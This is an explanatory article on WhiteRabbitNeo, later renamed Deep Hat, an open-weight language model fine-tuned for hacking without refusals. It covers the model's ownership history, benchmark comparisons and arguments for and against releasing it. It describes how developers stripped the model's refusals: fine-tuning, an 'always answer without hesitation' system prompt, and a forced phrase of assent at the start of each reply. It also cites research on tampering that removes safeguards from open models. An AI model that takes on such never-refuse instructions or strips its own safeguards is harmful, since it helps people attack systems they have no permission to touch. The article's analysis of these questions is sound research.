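# WhiteRabbitNeo: an open-weight language model built for hacking

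## What is WhiteRabbitNeo, and who made it?

WhiteRabbitNeo is a series of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made for attacking and defending computer systems. The developer Migel Tissera released the first model in December 2023. Kindo, a Californian startup that sells AI software to companies, took over the project in 2024 and renamed it Deep Hat in 2025. The models attracted attention because they answer hacking questions that mainstream chatbots refuse to answer, and because anyone could download them and run them privately.

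A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. "13B" in a model's name means it has about 13 billion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can't see what a downloaded copy produces and can't recall it. Tissera and Kindo mostly use the term "open source", which strictly speaking would also cover the training data and code.

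Training a large model from scratch costs far more than a small project can afford, so Tissera started from base models, which others had already trained, and trained them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This further training is called fine-tuning. The base models came from Meta (Llama) and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen).

Mainstream chatbots refuse requests that they were trained to treat as harmful. The makers of WhiteRabbitNeo call a model that seldom refuses "uncensored". Kindo's *How AI Model Censorship Impacts Cybersecurity* (2025) lists three places where a developer can set such limits: training, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), and filters on the finished answer. On David's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, a launch page on the software site Product Hunt, a visitor asked how the model differed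 from those of the big laboratories. Tissera answered that it intentionally had no safety alignment.

The model's intended users include red teams, security staff who attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Part of their job is writing exploits, code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. An exploit works just as well for someone without permission. Andy Manoske, Kindo's vice-president of product, acknowledged this in SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, calling the model dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

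### Tissera's first models

Tissera published the first model, which had 13 billion parameters, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. *WhiteRabbitNeo 13B v1* (2023), a listing by the model-hosting company Featherless, gives the date as 17 December 2023. That is consistent with *WhiteRabbitNeo-13B-GGUF* (2023), a copy that TheBloke converted to a format suited to ordinary computers and uploaded on 21 December. So within four days, a version that Tissera did not manage was also circulating.

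On the model card, the page published with a model to describe its purpose, licence and use, WhiteRabbitNeo called the release a "public preview" of the model's capabilities. It also aimed to assess the societal impact of such an AI, but did not explain how. In the card's sample conversation, a user asks how to attack a wifi network. The reply lists eight steps, from scanning for nearby networks to cracking the password, taking data and clearing up the traces, followed by a reminder that all of this needs the network owner's permission. The system prompt in the card's example program ends with the instruction "Always answer without hesitation."

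The licence combined Meta's terms for Llama 2 with the project's own restrictions. Among other things, users agreed not to break any law with the model, use it for military purposes "in any way", or spread falsehoods meant to harm others. They also took sole responsibility for what they did with it and agreed to indemnify its creators. These terms would generally allow hacking with the system owner's permission. They prohibit unauthorised hacking because it is illegal, but include no way to find out who has done it.

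Larger models followed quickly. On the 13B card, WhiteRabbitNeo had already announced that a 33B model was in beta on the project's website, and it posted the weights of that model, 33B v1, the same winter. An improved v1.5 was out no later than 13 February 2024, when ExAi uploaded *WhiteRabbitNeo-33B-v1.5-exl2-3.0* (2024), another converted copy. On the v1.5 card, WhiteRabbitNeo repeated the "public preview" wording and listed fifteen topics that the model covers, most of them standard in a security audit, such as open ports, default passwords, outdated software, injection flaws and buffer overflows. It also promised that the project's web application would always serve the newest model, so people without the hardware for 33 billion parameters could chat with it there.

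Tissera also published four datasets in January 2024, each with between 7,500 and 11,500 entries, according to the WhiteRabbitNeo account on Hugging Face. The early project therefore released data as well as weights, and in that respect "open source" was a fair description of it.

### Kindo's part

Kindo's own staff have contributed to the common impression that the company created WhiteRabbitNeo. In *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3*, Bryan Vann (2025), Kindo's chief technology officer and cofounder, explained why "we built" WhiteRabbitNeo, which had launched in December 2023. Manoske told SecurityWeek about the time "when we created" it. In Kindo's webinar *Deep Hat v2*, the moderator, a Kindo engineer, introduced the model as developed in house.

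The dates rule this out for the early models. Tiffany Long, who presented the model on Product Hunt, named Tissera as its creator and said that Kindo's founder, Ron Williams, got excited about the project after a conversation in the spring of 2024. By then, the 13B model and both 33B models were already public.

Kindo's accounts of what happened next differ slightly. In *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo*, Williams told the project's users that the two sides had first discussed a licence. After a couple of weeks of talks, Kindo offered to bring both WhiteRabbitNeo and Tissera "fully into Kindo". Tissera would keep training the models, with the title of adviser. Kindo would change nothing for at least 30 days, then move the free chat service to its own platform. In an accompanying message, Tissera wrote that the project had needed either an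 equity investment or a strategic partner to grow, and that the deal provided both.

Williams's announcement is undated, but on 15 July 2024 SiliconANGLE's *Kindo raises $20.6M to secure enterprise AI management* (2024) reported the acquisition, together with a funding round. Kindo's main product then was a platform through which a company's staff could use many AI models, with central control over who had access to what. WhiteRabbitNeo was to become one of those models.

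Two months later, the wording had changed. Product Hunt's *WhiteRabbitNeo* (2024) dates the model's second launch on the site to 26 September 2024, after Tissera's project first launched there on 22 January. For the second launch, Long wrote that Kindo had decided to support the project "as a sponsor". Townsend's (2024) SecurityWeek article, published on 30 October, used the phrase "primary sponsor".

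"Acquired" is the more accurate description of Kindo's role, because it conveys who was in charge. Williams and Tissera both announced the deal, and Tissera used that word. Kindo also renamed the model a year later and built a closed successor on it, which a mere sponsor probably couldn't have done. Both descriptions can still be true, since a company can own a project and present itself to outside contributors as the sponsor of a community effort.

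Development changed hands more slowly than ownership. The updates to versions 2 and 2.5 on Hugging Face in August and October 2024 still came from Tissera's account. By the time of Deep Hat v2, the webinar's moderator described herself as one of three researchers responsible for the model, under Kindo's head of applied AI research. So it is roughly right to say that Kindo made the latest Deep Hat, though not WhiteRabbitNeo in its first months.

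### The releases

The table gives the day of publication or launch if known, and otherwise the month or the latest possible date.

| Release | Date | Size | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteRabbitNeo 13B v1 | 17 December 2023 | 13B | Llama 2 | Llama 2, with added restrictions |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 33B v1 | Winter 2023–24 | 33B | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 33B v1.5 | By 13 February 2024 | 33B | DeepSeek Coder | DeepSeek Coder, with added restrictions |
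| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B v1.5a | By 10 March 2024 | 7B | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 2 | August 2024 | 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5 | 28 September 2024 | 7B | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Apache 2.0 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo V3 | 15 May 2025 | 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Deep Hat V1 | Name announced 29 July 2025 | 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Apache 2.0 |
| Deep Hat v2 | After July 2025 | 30B | An open-source foundation model | Proprietary |

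Some rows are less certain than others. The base model is inferred from the licence for the 33B models and the smaller 7B v1.5a, all of which WhiteRabbitNeo published under DeepSeek's licence. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 WhiteRabbitNeo 2 8B* (2024) gives the licence for only the smaller of the two version 2 models; the 70B model has the same base. The date of version 2.5 comes from Featherless' *WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5 Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B* (2024), and the official WhiteRabbitNeo repository confirms its licence. The base and licence for V3 come from Hadisur's *WhiteRabbitNeo-V3-7B*, a copy of the model with its card. The list leaves out an 8B version 2.0 built on the earlier Llama 3, for which a date is missing.

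Three releases of around 7 billion parameters followed the 70B model of August 2024. They are small enough to run on a high-end MacBook, as Vann pointed out for V3, so a user with a good laptop doesn't need a cloud provider, one of the few parties who might notice misuse of an open-weight hacking model.

Kindo's press release for V3 (Kindo, 2025) called WhiteRabbitNeo the world's first cybersecurity AI. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival security model, makes a more modest claim, counting WhiteRabbitNeo among the earliest open-source language models for cybersecurity. The report ties this distinction to the Llama 3.1 family, which WhiteRabbitNeo did not adopt until version 2, eight months after its first release.

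### How many people downloaded it

At the Product Hunt launch in September 2024, Long wrote that the models had been downloaded over 117,000 times, including versions since deleted, and the datasets over 5,000 times. These are the company's own promotional figures, and they are plausible but hard to check against public data. Hugging Face model pages show downloads over the last month, and the 13B model's page showed 461 at one later point.

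The download count doesn't show how many people used the model. One person may download it several times, and automated systems download models too, while a single download can serve a whole company or be passed on as copies that aren't counted. Vann later wrote of "hundreds of thousands of users" across 1,400 enterprises, a much stronger claim than the download count, but gave no method for it. The safest reading is that interest was substantial and that nobody has published a reliable count of the model's users.

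### From open weights to Deep Hat

Kindo announced the new name, Deep Hat, on 29 July 2025, just before Black Hat USA, a big annual security conference where the company had a stand. Kindo (2025) said the name would reflect the model's community roots and its role in adversarial AI, red teaming and infrastructure automation. This is marketing language and explains little, since it is not obvious why the old name reflected those community roots any less. Kindo mentioned no legal dispute and no wish to distance itself from the model's reputation. In the same press release, it called Deep Hat "open-source" in one paragraph and referred to the company's "proprietary LLM" in the next.

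Deep Hat V1 appears to be WhiteRabbitNeo V3 under a new name. The two have the same size, base and licence. Featherless' *DeepHat V1 7B* (2025) dates the repository to 25 April 2025, three months before the name became public. The strongest evidence is a settings file distributed with DeepHat, which still contains a default system prompt describing the model as WhiteRabbitNeo, developed by Kindo, and as never refusing to answer. The file also inserts a fixed phrase of assent at the start of each reply, before the model generates any text. Kindo's version numbers don't clarify the relationship, because its July press release also advertised a "Deep Hat V3 32B", which matches neither V1 nor the 30B model that Kindo later called v2.

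Deep Hat v2 is a real break from v1, including in its technical design. On its product page, also titled *Deep Hat v2*, Kindo describes the model as having open-source roots but as having become its "proprietary security model". V1 is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). V2 is a mixture of experts. Its weights fall into groups, and a learned switch activates only a few groups for each token, so a large model needs an amount of computation closer to that of a small one. According to the webinar, this let Kindo raise the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens on the same hardware.

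DeepHat's official Hugging Face account doesn't have the v2 weights. In May 2026 it offered one model, V1-7B, and no datasets. V2 is "proprietary" in the sense that Kindo chooses who gets it, but customers can run it on their own machines as part of Kindo's platform.

Kindo describes the closed model as designed for private execution, but the open-weight V3 already ran privately on a laptop, so that cannot be the whole reason for closing it. Vann came closer to a commercial explanation in the webinar, calling the model's specialised security knowledge a "key differentiator" for a platform that otherwise runs the same models as everyone else. The change applies only to new versions. Kindo leaves the original project available "for reference", and other people, including TheBloke and Hadisur, host copies in their own accounts.

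## Did the training make it better at hacking, or only more willing?

Outside tests suggest that the training mostly made the model more willing. In Cisco's tests, version 2 showed no more security knowledge than the Llama models that Tissera started from. Deep Hat V1 did much better than a related general model on questions about published vulnerabilities, but not on security knowledge as a whole. The few tests of practical hacking show no clear advantage either.

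Fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge, its willingness to answer, or both. A model can refuse to explain an attack it could describe correctly, or answer every question and get half of them wrong. So if a mainstream chatbot refuses a hacking question that WhiteRabbitNeo answers with confident step-by-step instructions, we can't tell from that which model has more knowledge of hacking.

Experiments on other models have made them more willing, more knowledgeable, or both. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the refusals from Qwen2.5-Coder, the model family behind WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5, freed abilities the models already had but created no new ones. In *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), fine-tuning on security examples raised every tested model's score on a security quiz but also weakened its safeguards. Cisco's chat model, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct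 Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.692 on a test about vulnerabilities, compared with 0.558 for Llama 3.1 8B, and still rejected or safely answered 92% of 400 malicious prompts.

### How fine-tuning removes refusals

In fine-tuning, a developer shows the model many example conversations and adjusts its weights slightly to make each example answer more likely. Models learn to refuse in much the same way, from examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on a large set of security questions with direct answers, it becomes less likely to refuse, often on questions outside the set too. This can happen even if the examples teach the model nothing new about hacking.

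A system prompt works differently because it doesn't change the weights. A language model continues the text it is given, and an instruction to answer makes a refusal a less likely continuation. The system prompt that WhiteRabbitNeo put on the 13B card includes such an instruction, to answer "without hesitation". Most of the prompt, however, instructs the model to reason more carefully by splitting a question into parts, weighing two or three lines of thought for each, and backtracking if they lead nowhere.

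The card's sample wifi exchange presumably shows the fine-tuned weights and the prompt working together. The makers did not publish the original Llama 2's reply to the same question, with or without the prompt, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning and the prompt each contributed. There also seem to be no published refusal rates comparing any WhiteRabbitNeo model with its base model. The makers' stated intentions, the design of the prompts and the sample answer are good evidence that the model became more willing to help with hacking, but they don't show how much more.

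### The training data

Kindo said version 2.5 was trained on 1.7 million samples of offensive and defensive security material, up from about 100,000 for earlier versions. The four datasets that Tissera released contain at most 46,000 entries in total, so outsiders can't check how many of the 1.7 million samples are near-duplicates or overlap with the questions in public tests.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) compares the data used to train several security models. It lists more than a million fine-tuning samples for Deep Hat, a figure from Deep Hat's website, compared with 28,000 for Cisco's model and 266,000 for the paper's own model, also called RedSage. But before fine-tuning, Cisco trained its model on 5.1 billion tokens of security text, and the RedSage team trained theirs on 11.7 billion. This step, called continued pretraining, uses ordinary documents instead of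 questions and answers, and Deep Hat did not go through it.

Fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach facts. Weerawardhena and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that adding new knowledge during fine-tuning makes a model more likely to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. They taught their model security knowledge mainly through pretraining and used fine-tuning for conversation and following instructions. If they are right, WhiteRabbitNeo's makers chose a method better suited to changing how the model responds than what it knows.

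Manoske told SecurityWeek that the sources included standard catalogues of software flaws maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit, and threat intelligence from services such as Open Threat Exchange. The model also learned to write firewall rules and configure cloud services, both ordinary tasks for a system administrator. Much of this material is public, and the base models had probably already been trained on a good deal of it.

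The same article credits retrieval-augmented generation with keeping the model's information current and eliminating hallucinations. In this technique, a program searches a database for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The program and database are separate from the weights, so someone who downloads only the weights gets neither, and that copy has no information newer than its training data. Retrieval must therefore be part of Kindo's hosted service, or of whatever system a user builds around a downloaded copy. It also works with any capable model, so it can't count as a gain from WhiteRabbitNeo's training.

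### Version 2 against Llama 3.1

The cleanest comparison comes from Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* of April 2025, because it sets both sizes of version 2 beside the Llama 3.1 models of the same size. Cisco used four tests:

- CTIBench multiple choice has 2,500 questions about security standards, regulations and catalogues of attack methods.
- CTIBench root cause mapping gives the description of a published vulnerability and asks for the type of programming weakness behind it.
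- CyberMetric has 500 multiple-choice questions drawn from standards, books and research papers, which human experts checked.
- SecBench has 600 questions in its English part, and experts wrote many of the benchmark's questions for a contest.

Cisco ran each test ten times per model, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The table gives the average share of correct answers, with the standard deviation across runs.

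| Test | Size | Llama 3.1 | WhiteRabbitNeo 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench multiple choice | 8B | 0.623 ± 0.012 | 0.629 ± 0.011 | +0.006 |
| CTIBench root cause mapping | 8B | 0.630 ± 0.024 | 0.631 ± 0.031 | +0.001 |
| CyberMetric | 8B | 0.848 ± 0.008 | 0.846 ± 0.006 | −0.002 |
| SecBench | 8B | 0.735 ± 0.011 | 0.738 ± 0.010 | +0.003 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 70B | 0.678 ± 0.008 | 0.680 ± 0.007 | +0.002 |
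| CTIBench root cause mapping | 70B | 0.709 ± 0.010 | 0.711 ± 0.008 | +0.002 |
| CyberMetric | 70B | 0.918 ± 0.008 | 0.917 ± 0.009 | −0.001 |
| SecBench | 70B | 0.832 ± 0.008 | 0.836 ± 0.008 | +0.004 |

All eight differences are smaller than the standard deviations beside them. On CyberMetric, the gap between the 8B models is one question in 500. The standard deviations describe single runs, and an average of ten runs varies less, so this comparison could miss a real difference. But even after allowing for that, the largest difference is only about 1.2 times the expected chance error, so it could easily be chance. WhiteRabbitNeo scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, so a tiny gain is possible. The average difference is about 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point.

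The tests can detect new knowledge. Cisco's own 8B model, which also started from Llama 3.1 8B, went from 0.630 to 0.720 on root cause mapping after continued pretraining. Cisco chose the tests and had an interest in showing its model ahead of its rivals, but it also reported that the model did slightly worse than Llama on SecBench, which makes the table more believable.

The comparison has a real problem, which is that the two models may have been tested differently. Cisco gave no model a system prompt, but it gave models without chat training five worked examples before each question and gave chat-trained models none. The appendices don't state which format WhiteRabbitNeo got. The 8B Llama in the table is the version without chat training, so it got the examples. If WhiteRabbitNeo did not, it should be compared with the chat-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 0.558 on root cause mapping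 in Cisco's later report. WhiteRabbitNeo's 0.631 would then be a substantial gain. Both models probably got the examples, because all eight pairs of scores would be unlikely to match so closely otherwise. The conclusion that version 2 gained no measurable knowledge depends on this inference.

These tests also measure knowledge about security. They don't require a model to write an exploit or measure refusals, so version 2 could have become better at writing attack code, or far more willing to write it, without its scores changing.

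### Deep Hat V1 against the Qwen models

The later models did change. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested Deep Hat V1, apparently the renamed V3, alongside Alibaba's general chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added SecEval, another multiple-choice test, and a CTIBench task that involves rating how severe a vulnerability is.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Deep Hat V1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
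| CTIBench root cause mapping | 0.572 | 0.664 | +0.092 |
| CTIBench multiple choice | 0.644 | 0.645 | +0.001 |
| CTIBench severity rating | 0.804 | 0.808 | +0.004 |
| CyberMetric | 0.859 | 0.869 | +0.010 |
| SecBench | 0.767 | 0.716 | −0.051 |
| SecEval | 0.870 | 0.880 | +0.010 |

The gain on root cause mapping and the loss on SecBench are both more than ten times the standard deviations, so they aren't noise. The gain is expected, because root cause mapping uses records of published vulnerabilities and Manoske named MITRE's vulnerability databases as training data. It also fits the increase from 100,000 samples to 1.7 million. Another possible explanation is that the training data included some of the test records and their answers. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the data.

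Deep Hat's base model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba trained specially for programming. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general-purpose sibling of that model, so some of the differences between it and Deep Hat may come from Alibaba's work. Deep Hat scored higher than the general model on a programming test (0.950 against 0.927) and much lower in mathematics (0.462 against 0.699), roughly as a programming specialist would. Isolating the effect of Kindo's training would require comparing Deep Hat with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which neither Cisco nor the RedSage team did.

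Suryanto and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Deep Hat V1 with a newer general model. Across nine sets of security questions, Deep Hat, which was trained on a million security samples, averaged 75.4%. That was well above Llama 3.1 8B (68.5%) but level with Qwen3-8B (75.7%), a slightly larger general model one generation newer than Deep Hat's base. Deep Hat again had a large lead on root cause mapping, 68% against 54%, but did worse than Qwen on the other sets overall. On the RedSage team's own multiple-choice questions about offensive skills, Qwen was slightly ahead, with 86% against 85%. This team too was presenting a rival model, but the comparison between Deep Hat and Qwen doesn't involve it.

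### Tests of practical hacking

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested hacking ability more directly than multiple-choice questions do. In each of 12 tasks, the model was given an ordinary user account on a test machine with one deliberate weakness and had to gain full control within 40 rounds. Each model had three runs, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded.

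A 7B WhiteRabbitNeo and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B each solved one task without help. When given a short hint about where to look, WhiteRabbitNeo solved three tasks and Qwen still solved only one. The researchers then added five techniques, including looking up reference documents and analysing the last result before the next step. Each model solved two tasks with the techniques alone. With both hints and techniques, Qwen solved eight and WhiteRabbitNeo solved five.

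WhiteRabbitNeo's training may have given it some practical knowledge that let it use a hint that didn't help Qwen. The advantage disappeared once Qwen could look up the same sort of knowledge. But a difference of two or three tasks out of 12 is weak evidence, and WhiteRabbitNeo often timed out, which no other model did. Probst and colleagues claim no statistical significance.

The result for refusals is clearer. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused in the study, and the researchers replaced it with an uncensored version. The ordinary Qwen model attempted the work unmodified. WhiteRabbitNeo's willingness therefore gave it no advantage here, and at least for the versions built on Qwen, the base model's refusals may have been less of an obstacle than the word "uncensored" suggests.

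The security company Forescout ran a broader but rougher test between February and April 2025. It gave about 50 models two tasks of finding a flaw in a short program and two of writing a working exploit. None of the 16 open models fully identified either flaw or wrote a working exploit, even for the easier program. Forescout tested WhiteRabbitNeo as a free online service and listed it with the commercial products, not with those 16. It didn't say which version it tested. In both finding tasks, WhiteRabbitNeo reported flaws that didn't exist. In the exploit tasks, it showed some understanding but wrote nothing that worked.

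The test used the hosted service, where any retrieval system would have been running. A database of known vulnerabilities wouldn't have helped much with reading an unfamiliar program, so the test doesn't refute the claim about current data. It does contradict the claim that the model no longer hallucinated. Forescout also concluded that fine-tuned models generally did better than similar general-purpose ones, so WhiteRabbitNeo's failure doesn't prove that specialised training is useless.

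Refusals rarely stopped the models. Only one of the 16 open models refused to write the exploit. Forescout presented the requests as legitimate security testing, and most mainstream models complied, though some needed persistent prompting. The three commercial models that solved the harder exploit task were all general products from large laboratories. An attacker in early 2025 would have got further with a capable model that sometimes refused than with WhiteRabbitNeo.

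When Forescout repeated the exercise in 2026 with eight new general models, all eight found both flaws. Four wrote the simpler exploit unaided, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-source Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder one. Part of the improvement came from the set-up, because the 2026 models worked as agents that could run commands and see the results, while in 2025 a researcher had carried out the model's instructions by hand. OpenAI's GPT 5.3-codex refused both exploit tasks. None of the eight was a hacking fine-tune, so the study doesn't cover newer versions of Deep Hat, but it does show that an openly available model can write exploits without special training for hacking.

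### Kindo's own claims

Kindo claims far more than these results support. It promoted version 2.5 as able to create novel attacks in more than 180 programming and scripting languages. A model built on Qwen2.5-Coder can plausibly write code in many languages, but the online service failed to produce working attacks in Forescout's test a few months later.

Kindo claims that Deep Hat v2, a 30B model, "decisively outperforms models up to 4x its size", naming OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Meta's Llama Scout. The claim covers hacking competitions, threat intelligence, the tools companies use to run their systems, and offensive security. On the product page, Kindo doesn't give scores, name the tests or describe how the models were set up. In a heading there, it describes the model as built for operators, "Not Benchmarks".

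The claim could be true. V2 is about four times the size of V1 and has a newer design, and general models have improved a great deal since V1. But even a confirmed win over GPT-OSS-120B would not show how much came from Kindo's training and how much from the unnamed base model. Cisco and the RedSage team could test V1 because its weights are public, but none of the studies here includes V2.

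## Why release a hacking model without refusals, and do the arguments hold?

The makers' best argument is that refusals hinder people who defend computer systems, and by 2026 the large AI companies mostly agreed. But defenders' needs don't justify giving such a model to everyone, and WhiteRabbitNeo's safeguards can't stop someone who has already downloaded it. The strongest point in favour of the release is that it probably changed little, because people with some skill can remove the refusals from ordinary open-weight models themselves.

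### Defenders need answers

Manoske complained to SecurityWeek in 2024 that, with the big models, "you can't ask security questions about your own infrastructure". A company that finds a flaw in its server needs to know what an attacker could do with it, and writing an exploit is often the surest way to find out. Manoske argued that a model has to be uncensored to help with this. He accepted that, as a result, the tool "can equally be used by adversaries". On the Deep Hat page, Kindo claims that censored models refuse "large portions" of real offensive and investigative work, but gives no figure.

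Manoske probably overstated how bad the problem was then. In Forescout's tests a few months later, most mainstream models did not refuse to write exploits for what looked like legitimate testing. The complaint has become more credible since. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warned in the October 2026 version of its customer help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, that its safety filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works.

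The obvious objection is that a company can give defenders these answers without a public release by first checking who they are. Several companies now do this. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security research and testing. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

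Vetted defenders also get far better models than WhiteRabbitNeo. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of Red customers in November 2026, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. WhiteRabbitNeo's sample answer about attacking a wifi network just ended with a reminder to get permission.

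The details of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in early December 2026, show who benefits from vetting and who doesn't. The programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person |
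| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may have to show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Work for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic normally retains data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. Approved users may still get some refusals.

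So a freelance tester who attacks clients' systems with their permission can't get the tier meant for that work by applying as an individual. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers the applicant's legal environment. It will therefore turn away some legitimate defenders because of where they are or whom they work for. All of these people can use an open-weight model without such vetting.

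O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies with large security budgets but not the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on. This overstates the case against vetting in general, since Anthropic accepts open-source maintainers for Defense Access and OpenAI is extending early defensive testing of its Astra model to more individual researchers. The argument is more convincing for the strongest offensive models.

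Kindo also defends the model on privacy grounds. A tester may hold a client's passwords and network plans, and may not be allowed to send them to an outside company. Running a model privately solves that problem, but this is an argument for any model with open weights or on-site installation. It supports WhiteRabbitNeo in particular only if ordinary models refuse the work.

The models in these programmes date from 2026, so defenders could not use them in December 2023. The case for an uncensored public model was stronger then than it is now, at least for defenders who can pass the programmes' checks.

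### Building in public

Tissera gave a different reason in a message published with Williams's announcement of the Kindo deal. Tissera recalled arguing in 2023 that someone needed to build an AI for offensive security, and that it was best to build it in public because visibility would bring "a level of transparency and accountability" to what people normally see as a "dark art".

Publishing the models did provide transparency, as Cisco's and the RedSage team's tests of Deep Hat V1 show. It did less for accountability, because outsiders can examine a published model without learning anything about the people using it. WhiteRabbitNeo wanted the first release to help it assess the model's societal impact, but it could have learned about misuse of downloaded copies only from news reports, police or users who volunteered the information.

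One could fairly reply that a secret hacking model would be worse on both counts, since nobody could study it either. Researchers who worry about open-weight models also value this access. Sirisha Rambhatla's team had just shown how fragile the safeguards of such models are, but she still called the models "essential to AI research and accountability" in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

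Kindo gave up much of this benefit when it closed Deep Hat v2. On the product page, it promises "full model transparency" but doesn't name the base model there. If building in public made the early models accountable, v2 is less accountable. Kindo can at least control access to v2, but on the same page it invites visitors to try Deep Hat for free and doesn't mention vetting them.

### Adversaries already have such tools

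Manoske also told SecurityWeek that it would be naive to assume adversaries weren't already developing a purely offensive AI, or hadn't finished one. The article presents this as the deciding reason for making WhiteRabbitNeo.

It is hard to reconcile with the article's opening, which says there was little evidence of AI-generated malware in actual attacks and cites the guardrails on large models as one reason. If the guardrails were holding attackers back, then a capable public model without them would help attackers. The article also cites OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT gave the adversarial group CyberAv3ngers only limited help, nothing beyond what public tools without AI could provide. This suggests another explanation, that the models of 2024 weren't very useful for attacks. In that case WhiteRabbitNeo did less harm, but defenders also had less need of it.

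The "adversaries" also differ in how much a public release helps them. A state agency can train its own model and gains little from a 13B model on Hugging Face, while someone who can't program gains more. The existence of secret state tools therefore doesn't show that a public release is harmless.

A better version of the argument is that anyone can turn an ordinary open-weight model into an uncensored one. The evidence for this is strong. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened.

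The researchers scored each modified model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only modifications that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, because a modification can make a model fully willing to answer but useless. One modification that exceeded this limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%.

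Every model, including the hardened ones, had at least one modification that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. The highest scores for ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of the last three open WhiteRabbitNeo releases, were between 0.86 and 0.90. One hardened model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, so a developer can remove some of a model's refusals by accident.

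This makes it hard to treat WhiteRabbitNeo as a special danger. If Hugging Face had deleted it, someone who wanted a model without refusals could have modified Qwen or Llama, or downloaded an already modified version, as the researchers in the Linux study did. WhiteRabbitNeo's specialist training does little to change this, since version 2 showed no measurable gain in knowledge over Llama 3.1.

The study measured answers to harmful requests in general but didn't check whether the models could write working exploits. Most of the tests were on small models, though early experiments with a 32B Qwen and a 70B Llama gave similar results. Modifying a model is also less convenient than using a finished one that comes with a chat website, which matters most for beginners.

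The argument also weakens the makers' case. If attackers gain little from WhiteRabbitNeo because they could modify Llama themselves, then security professionals also gain little, since they have the same access to Llama and often more skill.

### The comparison with Metasploit

Manoske said that Kindo thought of WhiteRabbitNeo as "an open source AI version of Metasploit". Metasploit is a toolkit of ready-made exploits for known vulnerabilities, which saves testers from writing their own. SecurityWeek endorses the comparison. Its article says that many people were hostile to Metasploit when HD Moore first developed it because they feared how adversaries would use it. Over time, according to the article, people saw that adversaries could produce their own exploits just as fast or faster, while testers gained a quick way to find weaknesses in their own systems. The article predicts that models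 like WhiteRabbitNeo could become mainstream in the same way.

The article cites no evidence for this history, so it is best taken as a security journalist's summary. Even if the history is right, it shows only that Metasploit didn't help people who could already write exploits, and it doesn't cover those who couldn't.

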